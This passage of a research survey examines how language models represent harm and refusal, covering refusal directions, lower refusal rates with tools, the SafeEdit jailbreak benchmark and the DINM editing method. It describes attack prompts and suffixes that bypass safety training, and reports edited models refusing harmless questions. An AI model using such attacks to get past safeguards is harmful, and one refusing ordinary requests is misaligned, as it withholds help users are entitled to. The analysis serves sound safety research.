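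Subtracting the hate category's own harmfulness direction from hate instructions changed the reply to the added question to "No" in 100% of cases, as did subtracting the direction for adult content. The direction for political campaigning did so in 32% of cases, and the average of all categories' directions in 52%. An editor who changes how a model recognizes one type of harm therefore cannot assume that the change will carry over to other types.

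### Disagreement about how separate the two are

A low cosine similarity between the two directions is weaker evidence than it seems, as *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) shows in a test that varied harm and alarming wording independently. It reports that removing trigger words from harmful prompts left the refusal rate at 100% and a harm probe's average score at 0.98. Harmless prompts with alarming words scored only 0.23, but 59% of them still led to refusals.

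An earlier version of that analysis used only XSTest, found a cosine of about 0.1 between the harm and refusal directions, and concluded that refusal depends on a separate feature. The later version withdraws this conclusion because refusals of harmless prompts with alarming wording had distorted the estimated refusal direction. When harm and wording varied independently, refusal mainly followed harm.

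The same objection applies less to Zhao and colleagues, who calculated their refusal direction mainly from harmful instructions that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. But they took their two directions at different tokens, and directions taken at the same token can be much more similar. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) took both directions from the position just before the reply. Wherever they could estimate both, the similarity was 76% to 97% of the ceiling for such a comparison.

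*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) also supports the distinction between detecting harm and refusing. It found that a multilingual model's middle layers detect harm in much the same way across languages. The change in the residual stream that accompanies a refusal is nearly orthogonal to the harm direction at every layer (cosine at most 0.10) and is largest in the late layers. The model can therefore detect harm similarly across languages but refuse at different rates.

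The better evidence that chat models recognize harm and decide to refuse in two separate steps is that harm can still be read from their activations when they fail to refuse. The cosine similarity between the harm and refusal directions seems to depend on the model, the tokens and the prompts, so a single value should not settle the question.

Refusal also uses only part of what a model encodes about right and wrong. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tracked OLMo-3 using checkpoints published from throughout its training. The directions that separate moral from neutral text settled during pretraining, when their cosine with the final version rose from 0.869 to 0.999. The refusal direction of the finished chat model had a cosine of only 0.155 with the corresponding direction in the base model. That is about twice the chance level, so the base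 model had a weak precursor of refusal, but later training built most of it.

Reblitz-Richardson tested what refusal depends on by swapping parts of a model's internal activity between matched requests, first along a single harm direction and then along more of the moral directions until the whole set was included. Swapping more directions changed the model's moral judgments more, but affected refusal about as much as swapping the harm direction alone. This causal test covers one model and 42 pairs of requests. In a looser comparison, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals drew on broader moral content, so refusal's narrow dependence on harm does not hold for every model.

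### One direction or several

Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction is enough to control refusal, but other directions may also control it. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for others in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families. They used optimization, rather than subtracting averages, to find vectors with two properties. Adding more of the vector must make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it must stop refusals of harmful requests without changing replies to harmless ones.

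They found whole regions of such vectors. Each region is a cone,

$$\{\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\},$$

without the zero vector, where $b_1, \dots, b_N$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another. With $N = 2$, this is the quarter-plane between two perpendicular arrows, and any arrow drawn inside it also controls refusal. A negative coefficient would let one part of the mixture work against another, which is why the definition excludes it. Every model tested had cones of up to five dimensions, and larger Qwen2.5 models supported more dimensions than smaller ones. The effect was uneven, though. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the directions sampled from a cone worked badly.

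Two directions can be perpendicular without being separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction also reduced the residual stream's component along the other in later layers, because those layers compute from what earlier ones leave in the stream. They therefore required that removing either direction leave the component along the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions in each model met this condition, each new one usually weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, combining them had a larger effect than using one, which suggests that they do not all act on the same mechanism. But Wollschläger and colleagues optimized all the directions towards the same target replies, which may have limited how different the mechanisms could be, and their search may have missed other regions.

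A model can also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of prompts, which included hate speech and help with crimes, but also requests beyond the model's abilities, questions too incomplete to answer, and harmless questions that models tend to refuse. In Gemma-2-9B, the refusal directions for different sets typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles. These results are compatible with the similarity of 0.89 that Zhao and colleagues found in Qwen2, because Zhao compared refusals of different harms, while Joad's sets also include refusals for lack of information or ability. The safety refusals in Joad's sets resemble one another more than they resemble the rest.

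However, adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy, asked for missing details or gave a softer deflection. Removing a direction was more selective. Without the safety direction, safety refusals largely disappeared, but the model still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the prompts that were incomplete or beyond its abilities.

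The number of refusal directions depends on the question being asked. A single vector is enough to increase or decrease refusal, but several directions contribute to it, and different reasons for refusing are represented differently in the residual stream. For safety editing, the number of directions matters less than the trade-off that strengthening refusal in general also makes the model refuse more harmless requests.

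### Refusal when a model has tools

The findings so far concern models that only reply in text. Many deployed models also call tools, which means that they write a structured command and other software carries it out, for example by sending a message or changing a file. Rodríguez and colleagues gave eight open-weight models harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs each harmful task with a tool that could perform it. They kept the request the same and changed the surrounding instructions. The table shows refusal rates for four of the models in three of the five conditions:

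| Model | No tools, reply in prose | Tools visible, reply in prose | Tools visible, told to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

Refusals fell in all eight models, by between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points from the first condition to the last. In the version shown here, making the tools visible while still instructing the model to answer in prose accounted for 23 to 62% of the drop. A system prompt that encouraged tool use without offering any tools had little consistent effect. Models with almost identical refusal rates in conversation had widely different rates once they could use tools.

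Rodríguez and colleagues tested whether the tool setting hides harm by applying a harm direction from the conversational setting to prompts from the tool setting. A randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen benign one 76 to 91% of the time, compared with 81 to 95% in conversation. The models therefore still represented most of the harm, though not in an identical form, since harm directions calculated separately in the two settings had a cosine similarity of only 0.22 to 0.71.

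The larger difference was in how much harm it took to produce a refusal. Rodríguez and colleagues plotted the probability of refusal against each request's position along the harm direction and defined the threshold as the point where it reached one half. In conversation, the threshold was below every harmful request for five of the eight models, so these models usually refused even the mildest. With tools, it fell within the range of harmful requests for all eight, so the models often failed to refuse the milder ones. Among the third of requests lowest along the harm direction, refusal rates in the two settings differed by 43 to 98 points.

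Part of the gap could come from measurement. When the models had tools, Rodríguez and colleagues detected compliance by checking for the relevant command, but they used another model to judge conversational replies. The wording around each request also differed, and they switched off the models' extended reasoning where possible. They could not tell which stage of training produced the gap. Still, an edit that teaches a model to refuse in conversation may change its behavior with tools much less, and a test that checks only the model's prose would miss this.

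### Two faults behind the same harmful answer

When a chat model tells someone where to sell stolen art, its internal activity may not have marked the request as harmful, or the model may have answered even though the request was clearly marked as harmful. Either failure can happen without an offensive word in the question or the answer, so the value vectors that promote swear words in GPT-2 would not reveal which one occurred.

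A model that complies with a harmful request may fail to represent the harm, or may represent it without using it to refuse. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that these faults need different repairs. The first needs more or better safety training data, while the second needs a stronger link between the model's representation of harm and its refusal. Refusal rates cannot show an editor which repair to make, because both faults lower them. Examining the model's internals could help, but this is difficult, and the same paper withdrew its own attempt to separate the faults with a probe.

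The best estimate of how often each fault occurs comes from a detector that Zhao and colleagues built from the harmfulness score. It flags a prompt as harmful if the score is positive. They tested it on harmful prompts that each model had answered, including three kinds of attack prompt. The figures below are the percentages that the detector still flagged:

| Harmful prompts that the model answered | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
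|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 93.9 | 59.3 | 54.6 |
| Reworded to sound persuasive | 41.6 | 65.0 | 75.0 |
| Placed inside an attack template | 100.0 | 100.0 | 53.5 |
| Followed by an optimized string of text | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |

The detector still classed most of these prompts as harmful, which points to the second fault. But it missed about 40% of the plain instructions that Llama-3 answered and 45% of those that Qwen2 answered. The models may not have registered the harm in these instructions, or the detector may have been too crude to pick it up, since it relies on averages from only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. The persuasive rewordings sometimes lowered the harmfulness score below zero, so an attack can also cause the first fault. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) compared models' responses to harmful requests in 18 languages and found both faults.

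Finetuning can make a model comply with instructions it still recognizes as harmful. When Zhao and colleagues finetuned a model on 50 to 400 harmful instructions paired with compliant answers, it began to answer new harmful instructions too, while its harmfulness scores for them barely changed. They suggest that finetuning may mostly change the style of the response. If so, an edit that trains a model on refusals could also change its replies without improving its recognition of harm, although they did not test this.

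Amplifying the direction that best detects harm may not control refusal. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) studied Falcon-Mamba, a model that processes text without attention, using harmful and harmless prompts matched for sentence structure and wording so that they differed only in meaning. A probe on the model's internal activity ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 99% of the time, compared with 54% for a probe that used only surface features. The difference between the average harmful and harmless activity controlled refusal, but amplifying the probe's direction did not. The same caution applies to the toxicity probe from GPT-2 and to any later edit that begins by training a classifier.

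A harm signal learned from requests also does not reliably pick out abusive language. Zhao and colleagues ran their detector on a moderation dataset from OpenAI that includes hateful text. The versions built on Qwen2 and Llama-3 flagged only 39.5% and 41.9% of the hate examples, while the Llama-2 version flagged 81.5%. After they added a small number of examples from the same dataset to the average taken over harmful requests, the first two rose to 91.9% and 91.1%. The internal activity of these two models did contain information that identifies hateful text, but the original average missed most of it. Zhao and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to the texts, most of which do not read as clear instructions.

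## The SafeEdit benchmark, where "detoxification" means refusing

Chat models often answer questions that their own internal activity marks as harmful, especially when someone puts the question inside an attack prompt. Wang and colleagues built SafeEdit to measure whether editing a model's weights can prevent this, and proposed an editing method called DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring). They wanted the edited model to refuse harmful questions, but they measured toxicity with a probe for toxic wording when they tried to explain why DINM works.

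### What SafeEdit contains

SafeEdit's 540 harmful questions fall into nine categories: offensiveness, bias, physical harm, mental harm, illegal activities, ethics, privacy, pornography and politics. Combined with the 48 attack prompts, they give 25,920 possible inputs, of which the test set uses 1,350. One example from Dong and colleagues tells the model to be a happy assistant, asks for a step-by-step plan for hacking a cash machine, and ends with "Excited! Here's a guide." This ending makes a refusal less likely because a model continuing from "Here's a guide" will tend to produce a guide.

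Each case includes an unsafe reply and a safe one. OpenAI's older model text-davinci-003 wrote the unsafe replies to the question inside its attack prompt. GPT-4 wrote the safe replies, which are refusals, to the question alone, so the same refusal fits any attack prompt that surrounds the question.

Even in SafeEdit's offensiveness category, the items are requests and the safe reply is a refusal. One item asks for help intimidating someone with foul language. Full compliance would produce both toxic language and harmful help, but a menacing letter without a single swear word would also fail. SafeEdit has no equivalent of the RealToxicityPrompts sentences that lead a model into abuse nobody asked for, so a model that insulted people who asked harmless questions could still get a perfect defense score.

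The same model can do well on one kind of test and much worse on the other. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, tested a way of steering models on both SafeEdit and RealToxicityPrompts and reported the average of the two as "detoxification performance". The table gives the percentage of safe outputs for Google's Gemma-2-9B, as a base model and as a chat model:

| Gemma-2-9B | SafeEdit | RealToxicityPrompts | Reported average |
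|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 62.30 | 57.63 | 59.97 |
| Chat model | 70.37 | 97.41 | 83.89 |
| Chat model with steering | 95.78 | 99.33 | 97.56 |

The chat model was already close to perfect on RealToxicityPrompts but failed on almost 30% of SafeEdit's attacks. Steering raised the average of the two scores by about 14 points, nearly all of it from SafeEdit. The gap between the scores is partly due to difficulty, because SafeEdit uses prompts designed to defeat safety training, while RealToxicityPrompts uses sentences from ordinary web pages. The average before steering, 83.89, is not close to either score, and a reader could take it to mean that the chat model had a moderate problem with abusive language.

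### How DINM edits a model

DINM needs only one case: an attack $X$ with its safe reply and its unsafe reply. It first chooses which layer to edit. The model processes both replies, and DINM compares the residual streams at every layer, choosing the layer where they are furthest apart:

$$\ell_{\text{toxic}} = \arg\max_{\ell}\; \lVert h_\ell^{\text{safe}} - h_\ell^{\text{unsafe}} \rVert_2 .$$

Here $h_\ell^{\text{safe}}$ and $h_\ell^{\text{unsafe}}$ are the streams after layer $\ell$ for the safe and unsafe replies, and the double bars denote the straight-line distance between them. Wang and colleagues call the resulting layer the "toxic layer". They edit only the output weights of its feed-forward block, the value vectors, which they call the "toxic regions".

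DINM then adjusts those weights in ten small training steps, each of which reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P_{W}(Y_{\text{safe}} \mid X) \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{W}(\cdot \mid Z)\,\big\|\,P_{W_0}(\cdot \mid Z)\big),$$

where $W$ stands for the current weights, $W_0$ for the original ones, and constants are left out. The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to give the refusal $Y_{\text{safe}}$ in response to the attack. The second term is the constraint on ordinary behavior. $Z$ is a general-knowledge question with its answer, and KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the edited model's next-word probabilities on that text have moved from the original model's. It is zero when they have not moved at all.

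Besides editing weights, DINM adds a short safety instruction, which Wang and colleagues call a suffix system prompt, to the model's input.

The loss rewards the model for refusing one attack and leaving its answer to one trivia question unchanged. The constraint includes no harmless request that resembles a harmful one, such as a question about aiming a slingshot, so nothing in the loss discourages the model from refusing those as well. Neither term penalizes the model for knowing how to carry out the harmful task, so it could do equally well in training by keeping all its knowledge of hacking cash machines and becoming more likely to refuse.

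### The defense scores

Five scores measure how well an edit works. For each test case, the evaluator edits the model on an attack prompt $a$ containing a question $q$, then gives the edited model an input and has an automatic classifier label the reply safe or unsafe. Each score is the percentage of safe replies to one kind of input. For *defense success*, the input is the same prompt used for the edit. The other four scores measure *defense generalization*, and their inputs are $q$ without the attack prompt, $q$ in another attack prompt $a'$, another question $q'$ in $a$, and $q'$ in $a'$.

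Researchers in this area usually restore the original model before the next case, as Dong and colleagues point out. The percentages therefore describe many copies of the model, each with a single edit, rather than one model with all 1,350 edits.

Wang and colleagues tested two models. Llama-2 7B is Meta's chat model, while Mistral-7B-v0.1 is a base model without safety training.

| Input to the edited model | Llama-2, unedited | Llama-2, DINM | Mistral, unedited | Mistral, DINM |
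|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited attack, $a$ with $q$ | 44.44 | 96.02 | 41.33 | 95.41 |
| Question alone, $q$ | 84.30 | 95.58 | 50.00 | 99.19 |
| Other attack prompt, $a'$ with $q$ | 22.00 | 77.28 | 47.22 | 95.00 |
| Other question, $a$ with $q'$ | 46.59 | 96.55 | 43.26 | 99.56 |
| Both replaced, $a'$ with $q'$ | 21.15 | 77.54 | 48.70 | 93.59 |
| **Average of the last four tests** | **43.51** | **86.74** | **47.30** | **96.84** |

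The generalization average excludes the first row because DINM trained on that input and its refusal. The average over the other four tests doubled in both models, a large effect for ten training steps on one example. The last test is especially demanding because neither its question nor its attack prompt appeared in the edit.

In Llama-2, the attack prompt mattered much more than the question. The edited model gave safe replies about 96% of the time with the attack prompt used in the edit and about 77% of the time with a different one, whether the question was the original or a new one. If the edit had mainly taught the model that a particular request was dangerous, the model should have been safer on the original question than on a new one when the attack prompt changed. DINM instead seems to have given Llama-2 a general tendency to refuse, which was strongest in contexts like the one used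 in the edit. This pattern is much weaker in Mistral, perhaps because all its scores are close to the maximum.

The unedited Llama-2 already gave safe replies to 84% of the plain questions, so the edit mainly had to add resistance to attacks, and the score on plain questions rose by only 11 points. Mistral had no comparable refusal behavior to restore. It gave safe replies to half the plain questions, and some of those may not have been refusals, since a base model can also produce harmless, off-topic text.

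Wang and colleagues also tested the models' fluency, question answering and summarization, and concluded that editing did relatively minor damage. Dong and colleagues later found that many "safe" replies in their own tests of DINM were repetitive text. To compare editing fairly with conventional training, Wang and colleagues used a separate test set, on which DINM with one example matched or beat DPO with a full training set.

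### What the safety prompt does alone

Because DINM combines a prompt with an edit, the difference between the first and last versions of a model does not measure the edit alone. Wang and colleagues ran the method without its tuning step and, separately, without its prompt. They reported an average of all five defense scores, including the one on the edited attack. For the unedited Llama-2, that average works out at

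$$\frac{44.44 + 84.30 + 22.00 + 46.59 + 21.15}{5} = 43.70 .$$

| Llama-2 7B | Average of five scores | Gain over unedited |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited, no prompt | 43.70 | – |
| Safety prompt only | 64.75 | 21.05 |
| Tuning only | 81.74 | 38.04 |
| Prompt and tuning (DINM) | 88.59 | 44.89 |

The prompt alone gains 21.05 points, almost half of DINM's 44.89, without changing any weights. Tuning alone gains 38.04 points, about 85% of the total. These gains overlap, so the prompt adds only about 7 points to a model that has already been tuned.

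One would expect this if the prompt and the tuning prevent many of the same unsafe replies. The unedited model fails 56.30% of the time. The prompt removes 37% of those failures, and tuning removes 68%, which leaves a failure rate of 18.26%. If the prompt also removed 37% of the failures that remain after tuning, the two together would leave a rate of 11.4%, and DINM's rate was 11.41%. The match may be a coincidence, since each figure averages five rather different tests, but there is no sign that the prompt and the tuning depend on each other to work.

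Anyone running a model can add a safety prompt, so the fairest measure of the weight edit is its gain over the prompted model, which is still substantial at about 24 points. General performance was also much worse with the prompt alone than with the full method, so the edit must offset some of the prompt's side effects.

How much a prompt helps depends on the model and the wording. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, a handwritten safety prompt raised SafeEdit scores by 10 points in the Gemma base model, 8 in the chat model and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. The same prompt lowered RealToxicityPrompts scores by almost 4 points in the Gemma base model and 1 in Llama-3.1-8B. An instruction to answer responsibly can evidently make a model less compliant with harmful requests without making its language less toxic.

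### What the "toxic layer" locates

Within each model, the layer that DINM chose hardly varied. In Mistral it was the last layer in all 1,350 cases. In Llama-2, which has 32 layers, it was layer 29 in 1,147 cases, layer 30 in 182 and layer 32 in 21. Wang and colleagues suggest that different harmful inputs trigger toxicity in the same regions, and that this is why an edit on one example generalizes. They cite as support that Mistral, whose edits were all at one layer, generalized better than Llama-2, whose edits were spread over three. But two models are a small sample, and these two differ in other ways, including whether they had safety training before the edit.

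The formula itself is biased toward late layers. The residual stream tends to get longer with depth, by about 4.5% per layer in GPT2-XL, for example, and two long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. Suppose that at layer 10 the streams for the safe and unsafe replies are each 10 units long and 60 degrees apart, so the distance between them is 10. At 4.5% growth per layer, the streams are about 26 units long by layer 32, where an angle of only 25 degrees gives a distance of about 11. The formula would choose layer 32, although the replies differ more in direction at layer 10.

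SafeLayer uses cosine similarity, which ignores length, and gives a different answer. According to *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026), it compares a model's internal responses to harmful and ordinary requests and finds that they begin to separate in a group of consecutive layers in the middle of the model. It then narrows that range by checking how scaling those layers changes over-refusal. SafeLayer also compares requests, while DINM compares replies. A model may recognize a harmful request in its middle layers and settle on the words of its answer in its late layers.

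DINM has no control for differences unrelated to safety. Any two replies with different words will produce different streams, so the formula would also return a "toxic layer" for two harmless replies, such as a soup recipe and a train timetable. *DSCD* (2025), a detoxification method that reuses the formula, criticizes DINM for treating a whole reply as one unit, which prevents it from picking out the tokens where the problem arises. DSCD also treats a model's last layer as its "factual region" because this layer is thought to hold the most factual knowledge. In Mistral, DINM identifies that same layer as toxic in every case.

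The choice of layer matters to the edit, though. Without the location step, DINM's five-score average fell from 96.55 to 67.88 in Mistral and from 88.59 to 80.26 in Llama-2. This supports late layers as good places to edit, at least for these models, but stored toxicity is not needed to explain this. Late layers directly influence the next word, and the tuning has only ten steps to make the model start its reply with an apology.

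*Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) also tried to locate toxicity, by comparing models' internal activity. It found larger differences in feed-forward blocks than in attention, which fits DINM's focus on those blocks, but the pattern varied between architectures and layers, and both kinds of component contributed. The study also suggests that disturbing the attention layers can trigger refusals that automatic safety evaluators then label toxic. If so, some of what it located may have been refusal rather than toxicity.

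### The claim that DINM erases toxicity

Wang and colleagues compared DINM with DPO and with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model directly on the desired replies. They wanted to see whether each method removes the source of unsafe output or only avoids it, as Lee and colleagues had asked about DPO in GPT-2. Following that study's approach, they trained a toxicity probe on the Jigsaw comments and used it to score the toxic regions of Mistral before and after applying each method. They also measured how much the activations entering those regions had changed.

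SFT and DPO shifted the activations but left the toxicity of the regions almost unchanged. DINM reduced the toxicity of the regions by 2.72% without shifting the activations. Wang and colleagues concluded that SFT and DPO bypass the toxic regions, whereas DINM makes the regions themselves less toxic. Their project page describes DINM as attempting to "erase" toxic regions.

The main problem is the probe, which was trained to separate abusive comments from civil ones, whereas SafeEdit's safe and unsafe replies differ in whether they help with a harmful request. Both replies to the question about cash machines are polite, but the unsafe one is a guide and the safe one is an apology. The probe is therefore unlikely to separate them, and it is unclear what a change in its score would mean for refusal.

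A toy example shows that the probe score and the tendency to refuse can change independently. Suppose the stream has three entries. Rudeness varies along the second, so the probe is (0, 1, 0). The third controls the opening of the reply, with positive values favoring "Sure" and negative values favoring "Sorry". A value vector of (0, 0.5, 2) then has a probe score of 0.5 and pushes the model towards compliance. If an edit changes it to (0, 0.4864, −2), the probe score falls by 2.72% and the model starts to refuse, but the change in the third entry causes the refusal, not the small drop in rudeness. An edit to (0, 0, 2) would lower the probe score by 100% and leave the model as compliant as before.

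The sizes of the two effects also fit the explanation badly. Mistral's generalization average rose from 47.30 to 96.84, while the toxicity measured by the probe fell by only 2.72%. A small change in the weights can have a large effect on behavior if many replies are close to the boundary between helping and refusing, so the explanation is still possible, but it needs evidence that the reduction in toxicity caused the improvement in defense. One test would be to reverse only the part of the edit that lies along the probe's direction and see whether the model starts complying again. Another would be to reduce the probe score by the same amount without training on refusals and see whether defense improves.

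DINM's design explains why the activations do not shift, which the project page calls an interesting observation. DINM changes only the value vectors of one layer, and their activations depend only on the residual stream and the keys. For the same input text, every activation in the edited layer is therefore identical before and after the edit. (Mistral's blocks have an extra gate, which DINM also leaves unchanged.) SFT and DPO can change weights throughout the network, so the activations shift. The contrast between bypassing and erasing thus partly reflects which weights each method was allowed to change, and Yang and colleagues' patching tests have since weakened the case that DPO works as a bypass.

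Wang and colleagues call DINM's adjustments "permanent", but the word applies equally to SFT and DPO, which also store their changes in the weights. DINM's safety prompt is not permanent, because it leaves the weights unchanged and can work only by changing the activations. In Llama-2 the prompt alone contributed 21 points, so the complete method relies partly on the kind of mechanism that Wang and colleagues attribute to SFT and DPO.

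Wang and colleagues were more cautious than a short summary of their work suggests. In the paper, they call the mechanism hypothetical and say they use the term "toxic regions" differently from Lee and colleagues. On the project page, they describe the analysis as preliminary, introduce the conclusion with "we speculate", and claim only that DINM reduces toxicity "to a certain extent". Their experiments establish that the edit changes the model's replies. It is uncertain whether the edit also removed anything from the model, such as the ability to write the harmful answer, and a Jigsaw probe cannot settle that.

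Later citations dropped some of this caution. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study, says the analysis "demonstrates" the difference between DINM and methods such as SFT and DPO, but keeps "may" for the claim that those methods merely suppress toxic activations. It also cites DINM as a way to remove "toxic knowledge" from a model's parameters. Readers of a toxicity study are likely to take that phrase to mean abusive language, which DINM's main experiments did not test.

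DINM's method can be applied to problems other than toxic language and harmful compliance. It needs a preferred reply and a rejected one, and it makes the preferred reply more likely by tuning the layer where the two differ most. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) applied it to programming, where the unwanted output is code with security holes. Of the methods tested, DINM improved security the most on average, by 11.27%, compared with 6.54% for UltraEdit, another editing method, and 1.46% for CoSec, which guides the model while it writes. Llama-3.1-8B went from 67.7% secure code to 79.2%. However, one model's code became less secure at two of the three temperature settings, which control how random the output is. Insecure code contains no insults, and refusal is not the right response to these programming requests, so any explanation of DINM's success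 based on toxic regions would also have to account for these results.

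## Re-tests of edited models and what a "safe" score counts

Every SafeEdit score depends on a program that labels each reply safe or unsafe. A full run produces 6,750 replies, five for each of the 1,350 test cases, which is too many for people to read. Two later studies re-tested DINM, examining the text of the replies and how the edited models handled harmless requests. Both found that a model can get a high safety score when it no longer answers anything properly.

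### What a toxicity scorer measures

Perspective API learned its scores from people who rated internet comments on a scale from very toxic to very healthy, according to the official description that Discourse, a forum software company, quotes on its Perspective plugin page. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* describes the tool as predicting how other people in a conversation are likely to perceive a comment.

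A toxicity scorer passes a polite guide to selling stolen art because the person the guide harms, the art's owner, is not part of the conversation. How much harm the guide does also depends on whether its advice works, which is unrelated to its tone. A rater who saw the guide in a forum might even have called it a healthy contribution.

Jigsaw built Perspective for moderators, but AI developers adopted it too. Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), an interview with Jigsaw's engineering manager Lucy Vasserman, reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data. Perspective was a reasonable choice for models that continued sentences, where the main worry was abuse, but it is a poor choice for deciding whether a chat model has refused.

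Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, measured how well such tools work on messages to a chatbot. They collected 10,166 opening messages that people had sent to Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, in spring 2023. Perspective set aside the messages that were almost certainly harmless, and four researchers labelled the rest. About 7% of the messages were toxic. These included attack prompts, 1.75% of all messages, which used harmless-looking text to trick the chatbot into producing toxic content. The table gives percentages for two existing tools and for two versions of a small classifier that Lin and colleagues trained themselves:

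| Scorer | Toxic messages caught | Attack prompts caught | Flagged messages that really were toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 2.7 | 1.2 | 90.9 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 11.7 | 10.5 | 84.3 |
| Classifier trained on Jigsaw comments | 19.0 | 4.7 | 57.1 |
| Classifier trained on ToxicChat | 68.7 | 83.5 | 75.9 |

When Perspective flagged a message, it was nearly always right, but it missed 97% of the toxic messages and almost 99% of the attack prompts. The classifier trained on the Jigsaw comments missed more than 95% of the attack prompts. Lee and colleagues, and later Wang and colleagues, trained their toxicity probes on comments of the same kind.

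Perspective fails partly because of the threshold. Lin and colleagues counted a message as flagged at a score of 0.7, which Perspective's website recommends. They used a far lower cutoff to set aside harmless messages, and in a trial it lost only 1 of 48 toxic messages. Perspective's scores therefore contain some information about whether these messages are toxic, but the recommended threshold discards nearly all of it.

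The ToxicChat labels apply to users' messages, not the chatbot's replies, so they are only indirect evidence about polite harmful replies. But both cases involve a harmful purpose expressed in ordinary language, which the scorer misses. Lin and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict from Vicuna's reply alone whether the user's message was toxic. It detected 54.4% of the attack prompts, compared with 83.5% for the classifier that read the message itself.

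According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until December 31, 2026, with no direct help for users moving to another tool, and the team planned to handle access requests only until February 2026. Once it closes, nobody will be able to use the original scorer to repeat the measurements in RealToxicityPrompts or those of Lee and colleagues on GPT-2. Open-source scorers such as Detoxify will still exist, but their scores are not interchangeable with Perspective's.

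### SafeEdit's classifier for answers

When Wang and colleagues built SafeEdit, they had trouble finding a reliable way to judge whether replies were safe. They considered public moderation tools too inaccurate, although they give no figures, and GPT-4 often declined to judge risky text. Some replies are hard for any judge to classify because a model can adopt the role an attack prompt assigns it without giving any forbidden help.

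They therefore trained their own classifier. They sampled 200 cases from each of the nine categories, 1,800 in all, and two experts labelled each response safe or unsafe, with a third settling disagreements. They used half of these labelled answers to train RoBERTa-large, a language model often used for classification, starting from the weights of an earlier model for judging replies to attack prompts. On a test set of 300 of the answers, the new classifier was right about 97% of the time (roughly 9 mistakes) and the earlier model 86% (roughly 42).

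This classifier measures the right target, since its labels concern the safety of an answer to a harmful question. But if about 3% of its labels are wrong, a method that scores 99 is not clearly better than one that scores 98. The classifier also has only two labels, so it must label a meaningless reply either safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues treated empty replies as neutral, reasoning that ignoring a request can itself be offensive, but they made no similar exception for nonsense.

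Dong and colleagues re-tested edited models in nine languages, so they could not use an English-only classifier and used a general-purpose language model as the judge. They chose Gemini 2.0 Flash because GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku often declined to judge harmful text. Two human annotators checked Gemini's labels on replies from one edited model, Qwen2-7B, and agreed with 95% to 98% of them.

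### One set of answers, three safety figures

Whether a reply counts as safe depends on the scorer. Suppose an edited model answers 100 harmful questions, and three programs score the replies. The first measures toxicity and counts a reply as safe if it contains no abuse. The second matches phrases and counts a reply as safe if it contains "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The third counts a reply as safe if a reader could not use it to do the harmful thing.

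| Reply (invented data) | Number | Toxicity scorer | Phrase match | Judge of actual help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal with a stock phrase | 40 | safe | safe | safe |
| Polite refusal in other words | 8 | safe | unsafe | safe |
| "I'm sorry", then an insult and no help | 2 | unsafe | safe | safe |
| Polite, useful help | 30 | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| "I'm sorry", then useful help | 5 | safe | safe | unsafe |
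| Useful help with insults | 5 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| One word repeated to the end | 10 | safe | unsafe | safe |
| **Safety score** | **100** | **93** | **47** | **60** |

The toxicity scorer gives this model 93% because it passes all 35 polite replies that contain useful help. The score is a fair measure of how often the model avoids abuse, since only 7 of the 100 replies are abusive, but it doesn't measure whether the model refuses to help. The phrase match gives the lowest score, 47%. It rejects eight good refusals for their wording but accepts five replies that apologize and then help, so it is not simply a stricter test.

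The judge that checks for actual help comes closest to measuring harmful compliance. Of the 100 replies, 40 give real help, and the judge counts the other 60 as "safe". But ten of those 60 consist of one repeated word, so only 50 are refusals that a person would recognize.

### DINM on harmless requests

Wang and colleagues saw early signs of damage in their own edited models. In one of their examples, Mistral responds to the stolen-art attack by saying three times in a row that trading in such items is illegal, and they mark the reply as safe. Edited models also refused harmless questions. When asked which city hosts the International Criminal Court, they usually replied that they were sorry and had no opinions or biases.

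DINM's loss includes a term meant to keep ordinary answers unchanged, but it had little effect. When Wang and colleagues removed it, the edited Llama-2's accuracy on trivia questions rose slightly, from 53.37% to 54.75%, and the edited Mistral's fell slightly, from 47.53% to 46.05%. This is not surprising, since the term uses only one harmless question.

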